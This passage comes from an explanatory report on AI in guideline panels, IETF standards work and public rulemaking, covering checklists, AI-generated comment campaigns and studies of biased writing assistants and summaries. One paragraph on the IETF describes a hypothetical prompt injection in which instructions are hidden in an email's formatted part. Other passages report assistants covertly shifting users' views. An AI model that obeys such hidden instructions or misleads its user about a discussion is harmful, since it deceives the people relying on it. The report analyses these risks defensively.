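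For future panels, they propose putting draft statements to the models during each round of voting, with the prompts and model versions fixed in advance. Members would treat the answers as outside evidence, not as extra votes. That would avoid the averaging problem, but members would still need to know whether the models tend to be cautious or bold. Kermansaravi and colleagues cite a simulated consensus exercise in which models favoured conservative positions. GPT-5.1, however, was bolder than the hernia panel, so a committee can't apply one standard correction.

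### A checklist that began with ChatGPT

The Guidelines International Network, which has more than 100 member organisations, has written the most detailed rules for using AI in guideline writing. Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines International Network*, set out eight principles: transparency, preplanning, additionality, credibility, ethics, accountability, compliance and evaluation. Additionality means that using AI should improve on working without it, for example by saving time or contributing ideas that people had missed. Accountability means that people direct the AI and answer for how they use its output.

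The network then used AI to turn the principles into a checklist. Its working group already had a general checklist for guideline producers, with 18 steps from budgeting to updating. In February 2024 the group asked ChatGPT what each step should include about AI. *GIN‐McMaster Guideline Development Checklist Extension for Integrating Artificial Intelligence* (Marques‐Cruz, Sousa‐Pinto and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened to ChatGPT's suggestions.

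ChatGPT produced 149 items, and people removed 117 of them. Of these, five repeated the existing checklist and 112 were not about using AI to write guidelines. Some concerned guidelines for using AI in healthcare. People modified 19 of the remaining 32 items and kept 13 essentially unchanged. They also added 17 of their own, for a total of 49.

Two members reviewed the list independently before the whole group revised it. The group removed nearly four-fifths of the items, which suggests that it was not merely approving a machine's work. It also added 17 items, which shows that members looked for gaps, a harder task than deleting irrelevant items.

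Even so, about two-thirds of the final items came from ChatGPT. Nobody drew up a list without it for comparison, so we can't tell how different the checklist would have been. Most of the bad suggestions were easy to spot because they were plainly off the subject. A stronger model would probably produce fewer of those, and its list would need closer reading because the bad suggestions would be harder to spot.

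The items on conflicts of interest survived unusually well. ChatGPT proposed eight, and in the first round of editing people deleted three, modified one and added one. They therefore kept five of the eight, compared with about one in five across the whole checklist. The six final items ask panels to:

- extend their declarations of interest to AI tools;
- disclose any intellectual property in AI that could affect a recommendation or the choice of a tool;
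- have a policy for managing these conflicts, such as keeping people with significant ones out of decisions about which tools to use;
- publish the conflicts and explain how the panel managed them;
- update the declarations regularly;
- say whether they used AI to assess or manage conflicts of interest.

These rules are sensible, and they require the same kind of disclosure for software that panels already require for drug-company payments. But they mostly cover people with a stake in an AI tool, and do not address whether the tool's supplier has a stake in the guideline.

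Two of the 14 authors, Artur Nowak and Jan Brozek, are employees and shareholders of Evidence Prime, which Nowak co-founded. The company makes Laser AI, one of the two tools in Cochrane's trial. Both men also helped write the network's principles. The checklist recommends no particular product, but a company that sells AI to evidence reviewers has an interest in how guideline producers regulate AI. The article declares both men's interests in a single line and does not explain how the group managed them, although the checklist would require a guideline panel to do so.

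The final checklist also advises guideline producers to form partnerships with AI providers or universities, and to work with AI developers on building recommendations into the developers' products. This may be good advice, but an AI company would also welcome it, and the checklist as printed in the article does not show whether each item came from ChatGPT, people or both. A record of each item's source would let readers check.

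The checklist has had only limited testing. *Protocol for the Creation of the Guidelines International Network–McMaster Guideline Development Checklist* (Marques‐Cruz, Sousa‐Pinto and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to consult future users such as WHO and England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). For lack of time, the group instead had a member of ARIA's steering group apply the checklist to ARIA's own 2024–2025 guidelines. The member found that the guidelines met 14 items and failed 11, and that 18 did not apply. ARIA had used AI to generate questions and outcomes and to help search for evidence, but had done nothing about conflicts of interest involving AI.

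The checklist did not exist when ARIA was developed, so ARIA could not have followed it, and the assessor deserves some credit for reporting the failures. But several people, including Bernardo Sousa-Pinto and Holger Schünemann, worked on both projects, so the test does not show how the checklist would work for a panel unconnected to the people who wrote it.

### What health bodies allow

All the major health bodies that have taken a position accept some use of AI and want people to remain responsible for the resulting guidelines. They differ more over what panels must disclose and how much of the work should be automated.

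About 70 guideline developers, researchers and others discussed the use of AI in clinical guidelines at an Australian workshop in 2026. According to *AI in Guidelines*, a summary from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), they thought AI suited structured, rules-based tasks such as removing duplicates, screening studies, summarising and taking minutes. They wanted people to treat AI output as a draft and to review, verify and sign off all of it.

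Minutes and summaries do not really belong on that list because, unlike finding duplicate papers, writing them requires someone to decide what mattered. The American Psychological Association's staff influenced its interrogation guidelines through support work of this kind. Workshop participants worried mainly about invented facts, inconsistent output and breaches of confidentiality, but a selective summary could mislead a panel without any of these problems.

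WHO's rules are more general. *Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy* (2026), a WHO discussion paper on health policy, says that AI should assist human judgement, not replace it. The risks it lists include opaque systems, concentrated power and the loss of human expertise. In January 2026, WHO also updated its AI guidance for staff and contractors. *Responsible AI @ WHO* (Pujari, 2026) explains that the update was partly a response to people using unvetted public tools for work. The outside experts on WHO's guideline panels are usually neither staff nor contractors, and none of the extra chapters that WHO lists for its guideline handbook is about AI.

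Under Cochrane's joint statement with three other organisations, authors must report any use of AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether to include a study or how certain the evidence is. They generally need not report help with spelling, grammar or the structure of a manuscript. This exemption avoids a lot of unnecessary paperwork, but changing the order of an argument can change what a reader takes from it.

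Authors must also declare their interests in the AI tools they use, on a form that Cochrane has required since 4 May 2026. But Cochrane's *Author Digest, March 2026* (2026) says that only interests directly relevant to the review's subject may count as a potential conflict. An author who owned shares in the company behind a screening tool and used the tool for a review of asthma drugs would have to declare the shares, but owning them would not normally limit the author's role. The rule is a reasonable way to address bias about asthma drugs, but it does less about an author's incentive to choose the tool or to report that it worked well.

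NICE, whose guidance influences which treatments patients in England receive, has gone furthest in planning to use AI itself. All its staff are due to get generative AI tools and basic training in 2026–27. NICE's *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation* sets a goal of halving the staff time needed for each piece of guidance by 2030. Faster guidance could help patients get good treatments sooner and replace outdated advice more quickly. But the plan has no matching numerical target for accuracy, and checking AI output properly takes some of the staff time that NICE hopes to save.

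NICE believes that drug and device companies already use AI to prepare the evidence they submit. In *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting*, it asks them to justify using AI and to present more explainable methods first where these are good enough. If NICE also used AI to review the evidence, a model could summarise analyses that another model had helped to produce.

The government is encouraging NICE to move quickly. The Department of Health and Social Care's policy paper *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) economic growth goals* (2026) includes an aim for NICE to finish ten full evaluations of AI in its own work by the end of March 2027. *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, 2026) lists longer-term ideas that would give AI a much larger role, including "committee simulation modelling" and literature reviews that AI agents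 carry out without human intervention. These ideas appear on a slide about the future, and NICE has not adopted them. It was still waiting for copyright approval before planning tests of AI for literature reviews.

NICE has a careful procedure for testing generative AI tools. *Governance and Safeguards to Evaluate Generative AI Tools at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, Merchant and colleagues) describes a guide under which testers set their measures of success in advance and keep the data used to develop a tool separate from the data used to judge it. A tool that does well can go on to a shadow test alongside NICE's real work. After an outside review, NICE added more on who is accountable.

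One of the first tests under the guide covers "Committee Discussion and Interpretation of the Evidence". In NICE's evidence reviews, the section where a committee explains its recommendations has nearly the same heading. A tool that drafted this section would record the committee's reasons, including how it weighed benefits against costs and why it discounted a study. Testers would need a record of the meeting from another source to judge the draft.

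## Machine-written contributions to the IETF and to a California air-quality rule

Guideline panels can decide whether to use a language model. The IETF, the internet standards body that argued over ML-KEM, has less control over AI use because anyone can write to it, and some contributors now use AI. In 2026 its participants began debating how to respond. In 2025, a public regulator in Southern California rejected a rule on gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing it, sent through a company that sells AI tools to campaigners.

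### Open entry and rough consensus

The IETF has no formal membership. Anyone can join its mailing lists, where most of the debate takes place, and anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless its authors update it. If a working group adopts a draft, participants revise it until the chairs issue a "last call" for objections. A draft that passes this stage goes to another last call across the whole IETF and a review by the steering group. If approved, it is published in the RFC series, which includes the IETF's standards.

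Most drafts never get that far. People submitted 3,274 drafts in 2025, according to the IETF, which published 208 RFCs that year. Also in 2025, 4,457 people sent 143,903 messages to the mailing lists, or nearly 400 a day. A volunteer who follows even a few of the 138 working groups has to leave a lot unread.

Because chairs judge rough consensus by how well a group has dealt with objections, a hundred notes of support should not outweigh one unanswered report of a technical fault. This offers some protection against a flood of messages, but chairs must be able to tell an informed objection from one that is merely fluent. A competent draft used to be some evidence of expertise, because it was hard to write one without knowing the subject.

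### Complaints on the mailing list

On 7 February 2026 Nick Hilliard started a thread titled *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups* on the IETF's general discussion list. He had seen emails in a couple of groups that were badly thought through and looked pasted from a language model. When other people pointed out mistakes, the senders replied with peculiarly polite messages that either admitted the mistakes or denied them. Hilliard suspected that people were giving a group's discussion to a model and pasting its answers back.

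He did not object to using AI to overcome a language barrier. He worried about the time it took to reply, because a person can send a model's answer within seconds, but a specialist may need much longer to work out whether it makes sense. This resembles the information capture that Wagner described, except that the sender no longer needs a large staff and may not want anything from the result. Kathleen Moriarty (2026) replied that she tells her students she can't be the first person to read their assignments, and asked whether the IETF's leaders had any guidelines in mind.

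Several people wanted authors to disclose their use of AI, at least in drafts. Brian Carpenter (2026) suggested asking people who submit a draft whether they used AI to produce it and, if so, whether they personally verified what the AI wrote. John Levine (2026) expected the people who wrote the worst drafts to lie. He thought some would not know enough English to understand the rule, and others might get a bonus from their employer for publishing an RFC. He still thought the IETF could ask, as long as it was ready for people not to comply.

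George Michaelson asked what should happen if someone discovered a breach just before publication. Brian Carpenter replied that if every earlier review had missed an error caused by AI, he saw no difference from a human error. This is a fair point about honest mistakes, but it is less reassuring if AI increases the number of drafts, because each extra draft leaves reviewers less time for the others.

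### Nottingham's warning and his tools

Mark Nottingham has worked on web standards at the IETF for many years. At its Vienna meeting in July 2026, he reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation* that AI-generated drafts were flooding groups, that participants were sending voluminous AI-assisted messages, and that some partly or fully autonomous bots appeared to be taking part. He said the effort of writing a draft or joining a discussion had become a less useful sign of commitment. Because the IETF's authority comes from its participants' expertise, he wondered whether its openness had become a vulnerability.

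Nottingham's slides contain no counts, so they are best read as an experienced participant's impressions. Hilliard had described much the same thing five months earlier, so it is less likely that Nottingham was generalising from a short period.

He also warned that "more of our understanding of proposals and consensus is mediated by LLMs". Someone returning from holiday might ask a model to summarise 300 emails and learn from the summary who agrees with whom. If the model leaves out an objection, that person may assume the objector has given up. If several participants and a chair rely on similar summaries, the omission could affect whether the chair declares consensus, even though every email is still in the public archive.

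Nottingham sees benefits too, such as helping busy people catch up and translating contributions in both directions. He built two tools to make that kind of use safer. One, ietf-llm, collects the IETF's emails, meeting transcripts, drafts and other records so that a model can search them. The other, ietf-skill, is a set of written instructions for AI assistants. Some of them explain how to read a group's decisions:

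- agreement among the most vocal participants decides nothing until a chair declares consensus;
- a poll during a meeting only gives a sense of the room;
- an email address does not establish whom someone works for, and a participant's view is not necessarily the employer's.

Other instructions let the assistant draft a contribution, but a person has to send it and understand it well enough to defend it. The instructions also call for disclosing AI's part in the work, citing real sources and persuading by argument instead of volume.

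These instructions sensibly correct mistakes that a model could easily make, but they could also spread a mistake of their own if many people adopted them. For example, one instruction tells assistants to respect settled questions and the chairs' procedural decisions. This would usually save time, but an assistant that followed it too strictly might discourage someone from raising a serious fault late in the process.

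The search tool could shift power in more than one direction. Nottingham suggests asking it to describe any bias the chairs showed at a recent meeting, which would give ordinary participants a new check on them. He also suggests asking what objections a proposal is likely to face, which could help an agenda-setter as much as an honest proposer.

Nottingham calls the tools early work and the instructions just his opinions. He doubts that tools will be enough, and asked the IETF to consider whether it is disruptive to have a model argue a position on a mailing list by itself, and whether it is harassment to announce that you are ignoring someone because you think they are a bot. The IETF already has rules for restricting disruptive posters. The *Statement on Clarifying Derivative Works Rights* (2025), from the IETF's steering group, the IESG, invokes them against people who repeatedly attach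 improper copyright notices. To apply those rules to bots, somebody would have to decide which posters are bots.

### Measuring machine-like style

In *Measuring AI authorship of IETF drafts* (2026), Jaime Jiménez, an engineer at Ericsson, tried to find out how much AI-written text was reaching the IETF. He analysed samples of up to roughly 2,000 words from each of 1,473 drafts from January to April 2026.

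A program first calculated statistics such as average word length, vocabulary range and the frequency of common filler words. None was much use alone, as even the best had a correlation of 0.46 with the AI signal and accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. The program then gave the statistics and the sample to several language models. In the current version, four models rate the writing from 0 to 10 on uniformity, hedging, specificity, depth and originality. Their combined assessments produce one of three results: clear, review or flagged.

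Jiménez found limited machine-like style that did not seem to be growing, although he thought it was too early to be sure. Strong signals often had explanations other than AI use. The median score was 56 per cent across 14 drafts in the DMSC group, but 12 per cent across 13 drafts in the group responsible for CBOR, a compact data format. Jiménez attributes the ranking of groups to subject matter, because abstract descriptions of frameworks resemble AI prose more than precise layouts of bytes do. A score of 56 per cent therefore doesn't mean that AI wrote 56 per cent of the text.

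The test also tends to raise false alarms about people writing in a second language. Jiménez cites Liang and colleagues' *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), which found that seven detectors, on average, misclassified more than half of 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. Such detectors look for predictable wording, and people with a smaller English vocabulary tend to write more predictably.

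Even a fairly accurate detector would work badly as a filter. Suppose that AI wrote a tenth of the 1,473 drafts, and that a detector caught 80 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 118 machine-written drafts and 133 human ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Jiménez raises the idea of adding a style check to the software that checks drafts for formal errors. This could be useful if it privately prompted writers to edit more carefully, but requiring drafts to pass it would be unfair, especially to non-native speakers.

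His test probably also misses a good deal of AI-written text. He instructed the models to lean towards "probably human" and considers the results too lenient. He thinks authors increasingly use AI but tidy up the text before submitting it.

### How both accounts could be true

Nottingham described a flood of machine writing, while Jiménez found only limited signs of it. This may be because they looked at different things. Hilliard's complaint and part of Nottingham's were about emails, which people write quickly and seldom polish, whereas Jiménez studied drafts. Jiménez also measured style, and a group can have too many drafts to handle even if most of them read normally. If people edit AI-written drafts well, the number of drafts could rise without changing the average style.

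A few prolific senders could also overwhelm two or three working groups while barely changing an average across more than a thousand drafts. And Jiménez's sample ended in April, three months before Nottingham spoke.

Jiménez's evidence rules out the possibility that crude, unedited AI text already made up most of the IETF's drafts. It can't show how many authors used AI or whether AI influenced their technical choices. Neither account identifies an IETF standard that AI changed, so AI-mediated influence on the IETF's standards remains possible but unproven.

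### A reader and a writer disagree

The most detailed discussion of these problems, *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (2026), came out of an argument between Chong Feng and Stephen Farrell, who then wrote it together. Feng, a non-native English speaker active in several working groups, had used AI to help write messages to an IETF list. Farrell, of Trinity College Dublin, thought the messages looked machine-written and stopped engaging.

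Farrell lists some tell-tale habits of machine-written messages, such as praising every question, but he is more disturbed by their lack of uncertainty. People who don't understand a message normally ask what its author meant, but a model tends to pick the most likely meaning and carry on as if it were correct. He also objects to long "walls of text" and to replies that arrive faster than a person could have written them. He argues that a reader who can't tell whether they are really talking to the sender has good reason to treat the messages as spam. He concedes that this won't work if such messages become common or if the signs disappear.

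Feng has an AI assistant scan the mailing lists for relevant threads, then reads the original messages and forms a position before asking the assistant to write it up in English. The assistant may also look for counterarguments. Feng checks that the draft says what was meant, sometimes over several rounds, and sends it personally. For capable engineers who find English difficult, this removes a disadvantage unrelated to the quality of their ideas.

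Feng's general rule is that people should originate ideas and AI should only help express them. The stated reason, that AI systems can't originate anything, is disputable, but the rule doesn't depend on it. Even if a model produces a better idea than the sender's, other participants need to know who holds a view and who can answer questions about it.

Both authors worry that a sender might unknowingly accept a draft that is more confident, more agreeable or more cautious than they intended. Feng finds that AI text tends to be artificially balanced and to commit to less than Feng means. This could matter a lot in a process that depends on judging the strength of objections. An engineer who believes a design is unsafe might send a polished message saying that it raises some considerations, and the chairs could reasonably conclude that the engineer can live with it. The people who gain most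 from translation are also the most exposed to this risk, because they are less likely to notice a change of tone in English.

Farrell and Feng also describe a hypothetical attack on participants' AI tools. An email can contain a plain version and a formatted version, and an attacker could hide instructions to an AI assistant in the formatted one. The public archive might not display these instructions. An assistant that followed them could give its user a false account of the discussion.

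Other IETF participants doubted that disclosure would achieve much. One thought that declarations of AI use could become like cookie banners, so common that nobody reads them. Another suggested that in-person meetings and the IETF's slow pace already offer some protection, because someone who relies heavily on a model would struggle to hide it over time. In-person meetings favour people who can afford to travel, though.

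Farrell and Feng tentatively recommend that senders form a position before using AI, check that the text is faithful to it, and be open about how they work. They also want readers to feel free to ask about AI use, without accusation. They still disagree about whether it would be good or bad if AI-assisted messages became impossible to recognise. They recommend most firmly that the IETF write guidelines, and point to a W3C document on the subject as one possible model.

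*The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* was published on 26 August 2026 by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region. It describes how, over about two years, a strong presumption against AI in such discussions softened into a view that it might be impossible to prevent, and then into suggestions that careful use could be a net benefit. The Farrell and Feng draft has no official standing, and the IETF does not appear to have adopted a policy on AI in discussions since August.

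### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff do the technical work. Unlike the IETF, it has a 13-member board that votes on its rules, and some members are elected politicians. Expert bodies that ask for public comments on their drafts could face similar campaigns, but politicians have more reason than engineers to care how many people object.

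In 2025 the board considered two rules meant to reduce smog by shifting sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. Manufacturers would have had to meet rising targets for electric models and pay fees on gas ones, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace. Agency staff estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. On 6 June the board rejected the rules seven to five. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reported that the board had voted to consider more alternatives, so the rejection was not necessarily final.

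Before the vote, the agency had received more than 20,000 comments against the rules through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C. company that calls itself an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. The agency's agenda items usually attract only a handful of comments. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink did not answer when the *Los Angeles Times* asked who had paid him.

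Government Technology republished the newspaper's investigation as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, but the evidence does not establish that AI generated the comments or that they swayed the decision. The article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later denied that it had used any, although the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. His denial is not independent evidence, but nobody has disproved it.

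### What the named senders told staff

The agency's staff had noticed that one email thanked the executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own staff had written, and that several messages came from the same CiviClick address under different people's names. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that an internal review of the emails' wording and technical data concluded that the emails were suspect.

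Staff then contacted 172 of the named senders, and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it.

Because 167 of the 172 people never answered, the sample could contain anywhere from three forgeries to 170. The replies are therefore too few to show that 60 per cent of all the comments, or about 12,000, were forged. They could overstate the rate if people angry at being impersonated were especially keen to reply, or understate it if people who had never heard of the agency deleted its email as spam. The agency rightly said that it could not reach a conclusion about the whole batch. Still, unless the three people who denied commenting had forgotten, their replies show a serious fault in how the campaign obtained or recorded consent.

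CiviClick had faced similar complaints in North Carolina, where two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the supposed senders had not written them.

Staff could run a better survey without much difficulty by picking names at random, trying to reach each person by post and telephone as well as email, and continuing until most had answered. In March 2026 Nastri said the agency was considering a more aggressive check.

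### Whether the emails changed the vote

In a sponsored article in a magazine for political campaigners, Klink claimed that "the platform made the ultimate difference" and that the emails had helped change the outcome because the agency's staff weren't used to receiving so many. People inside the agency told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision.

However, a consultant promoting a campaign has good reason to exaggerate its effect. When the newspaper later questioned him, Klink said the emails were part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments, about 100 business and community groups and a candidate for governor had opposed the rules. He defended the campaign, saying it was a way to inform residents about costs the agency had explained badly and to make it easy for them to contact the board.

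The board also faced a lot of other pressure. LAist's *As SoCal air regulators try to phase out polluting appliances* found that a business group's consultant had drafted nearly identical letters for several local governments, a tactic that doesn't require AI. LAist also reported that, the day before the vote, a federal prosecutor threatened to sue if the board passed the rules. About 250 people joined the board's meeting, and many opponents worried about the cost of new appliances and home upgrades.

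Lobbyists had also won large concessions before the vote. An earlier version of the rules would have cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 10 tons a day, compared with 6 in the final version, according to Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades*. Holly Mitchell, a Los Angeles County supervisor on the air district's board, said after the vote that industry lobbying had already heavily weakened the proposal.

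Two members changing sides would have reversed the vote, so even a small effect could have mattered. To show that the emails changed the outcome, an investigator would need evidence of how members meant to vote before the emails arrived, such as private notes, messages or testimony. Without such evidence, the campaign's influence is plausible but unproven, and any contribution from AI is even less certain.

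### Forged comments before and since

Political campaigns could forge comments in bulk well before they had language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, and received more than 22 million comments. In 2021 New York's attorney general concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million, and one college student who supported the rules submitted more than 7.7 million under invented names. The commission repealed the rules, as its chairman had proposed before most of the comments arrived, so the fake comments may not have affected the result.

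Many of the comments in the broadband campaign repeated the same few texts, which made them easier for researchers to spot. A language model can word each comment differently, but it can't supply the names of real local people, and the names used in Southern California exposed the campaign there.

A smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area opposed a rule that would phase out gas water heaters. Regulators were considering when to enforce the rule, and in the spring of 2026 their staff recommended a one-year delay. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI had sent at least 85 of the opposing letters on behalf of the Bay Area Council, a business group. At least ten went out in people's names without their consent, according to the *San Francisco Chronicle*.

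Green also found that Chevron, a member of the council, had given it about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The council did not say what the money was for. Takemura dates the emails she describes to 2025, so the payment may not have funded them.

In November 2026 the Bay Area's board voted to go ahead with its standards (Sierra Club, *Bay Area Air District moves forward with nation’s strongest water heater standards*, 2026). By then its members knew about the disputed letters, whereas the Southern California board had voted without knowing about them. This suggests that exposing such letters before a vote can help, although the Bay Area campaign was also far smaller and the two boards face different voters.

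In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked prosecutors to investigate both campaigns, in a letter the environmental group publicised in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). California also enacted a bill that, as introduced, excluded AI systems from terms such as "person" and "member of the public" in its laws on open meetings, public records and rulemaking, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of *SB 1159* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records no votes against the final version in either house, and the governor had signed it by 30 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026).

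The law should help an agency that receives comments from an autonomous bot. It would probably have done little about the emails in Southern California, which were sent under people's names. In its analysis of *SB 1159* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also noted that AI has made it easier for people to take part by helping them draft comments. An agency that ignored every comment written with AI help would silence some of these people.

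The South Coast agency is considering a secure website for comments and a check that each sender is human. Dylan Plummer, a Sierra Club campaigner who wants an investigation into the emails, fears that these barriers will discourage real people from commenting. A less intrusive option would be to email each named sender a copy of the comment and ask them to confirm it before staff count it.

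## Experiments on whether AI drafts and summaries change what people decide

Researchers can test whether an AI tool changes what people write or believe by giving it to some people at random and comparing them with the rest afterwards. No such comparison is possible for the South Coast board's vote, which cannot be rerun without the emails. They have used random assignment to test writing assistants and chatbots built to persuade. Other researchers have compared AI mediators with human ones and checked AI summaries against the originals. Nearly all of this work used members of the public or published documents, so it is only indirect evidence about expert committees.

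### Writing with a biased assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) was an early test. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to argue one side. Another 500 people judged the posts. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts and the writers' own opinions in a survey afterwards.

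*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a later paper by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone. Some had an autocomplete tool that kept suggesting phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. Others read a list of the model's arguments before writing without the tool.

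On a five-point scale, people who used the tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the arguments themselves can't be the whole explanation. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent of users who accepted none of the suggestions, though this finding is less secure than the main one because those users selected themselves. Still, deleting a model's bad sentences may not remove its influence on the drafter.

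In the other experiment, researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They warned some users beforehand that the AI assistant was biased, and told others right afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in users' opinions. Most users called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

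Warnings have worked better in conversations with chatbots. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a benefit. In a US experiment with 2,144 people, the strongest message about a chatbot's possible bias cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28 per cent. People who know that a chatbot may be biased can discount its arguments, but writers using autocomplete work its suggestions into their own essays and may find it hard afterwards to separate the tool's opinion from theirs.

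That explanation is a guess, because the experiments were not designed to find out why opinions shifted, as Williams-Ceci told Dolan. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or have the tool's points fresh in mind. The researchers also measured only short-term effects. If the shift lasts even a few days, a committee's drafter could arrive at a meeting sincerely holding the tool's view, and the other members would not learn this from a note that AI had helped with the draft.

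### Summaries that overstate the evidence

Committee members who draft nothing may still rely on a model's summary of the research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, which came from leading scientific and medical journals. They looked for three ways of making a conclusion broader:

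- dropping a quantity, so that a result for 75 per cent of the patients in a trial becomes a result for "patients";
- changing the past tense to the present, so that a finding about the people in one study seems to apply generally;
- turning a finding into advice, so that "patients benefited from the therapy" becomes "doctors should recommend the therapy".

Turning findings into advice matters most for a clinical guideline, because that is the panel's job. If a summary already contains a recommendation, that recommendation was made without the weighing of benefits and harms that GRADE requires.

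Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. The number rose to 80 when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies, and this instruction made broad conclusions more common across the models as a whole. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Setting a model to produce its least random output cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 per cent.

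Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the full-length medical articles with summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models.

The newest models tested date from early 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current models perform. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the evidence justified each broad conclusion or ask anyone to make a decision using the summaries. The result for the accuracy instruction is still useful because a secretariat would probably try that instruction first.

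### Speakers missing from the record

In meeting minutes, it matters who raised an objection as well as what the objection was. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested how well AI summaries preserve both, using 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006. Five models produced 2,000 summaries. The researchers then had a different model reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and scored how closely the reconstruction matched the speech.

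Speaking order clearly affected how well four of the five models represented speakers, and had a smaller effect in GPT-5. Two Claude models represented early speakers best. Two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favoured the last speakers and left out many people from the middle of the debate. The models represented speakers of less widely used languages less well, even when working from official English translations, and represented parties left of centre better than others.

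Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention did not reduce the effect of speaking order. The effect did shrink when the models summarised each speech separately, merged the results by theme (issues, positions, arguments and proposals) and only then wrote the full summary. This method takes more work, but a committee's staff could easily copy it. It did not remove the gaps between languages and parties.

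A good summary gives more space to a serious objection than to a repeated one, so equal treatment isn't quite the right standard for minutes. Cunningham and colleagues also had few speeches in the less common languages, and their scoring software works less well on those languages. Even so, minutes should not omit an engineer's report of a fault because it came halfway through a long discussion.

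Cunningham and colleagues did not test whether such omissions change later decisions. Two studies come closer to an ordinary meeting. In *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025), people took notes on a ten-minute video with three levels of AI help, from a bare transcript to finished blocks of notes, and engaged less with the material when AI did more. In *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026), teams received AI feedback on how inclusive their meetings were. Members tended to report that the feedback had influenced who took part, but the quality of the meetings did not measurably change. Neither study examined decisions based on AI notes.

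### Drafting a group's common position

In 2024 Tessler and colleagues introduced the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for a group to agree on. Each participant writes an opinion on a question. One model turns the opinions into several possible group statements, and another predicts how strongly participants would endorse each one. Participants then criticise a draft statement, and the machine revises it.

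*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the statements written by an AI mediator, and that these statements took account of dissenting opinions as well as the majority view. *Habermolt* (2026) reports that the AI mediator received better ratings than human mediators in a large British study. This is good evidence that a model can write a statement people like, but the preference was modest and doesn't show that the statements' recommendations were sound.

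*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine does not inform participants and relies on them already knowing the subject. Specialists usually would, but the machine has no way to correct a mistake that the whole group shares. A statement can also win wide support by being vague, as the psychologists' interrogation guidelines did. A tool that selects for endorsement could produce such vague wording without anyone asking for it.

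*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not propose organising discussion around reaching agreement. Palomo Hernández argues that the choices of training data, what to optimise and how to combine opinions build a particular idea of what deliberation is for into the AI mediator. Whoever configures an expert body's mediator therefore makes some of the choices that the body's procedural rules normally settle.

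In a follow-up, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and colleagues define common ground as what participants accept for the purposes of the conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. They also describe a different use, in which the machine lists what a group agrees and disagrees on as an agenda for the group's next discussion. This would suit a standards committee better, because a consensus process needs to find objections as well as agreement. But the machine's output would then shape the agenda, and a chair could use its predictions of what each member would endorse to steer the result.

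### AI against expert persuaders

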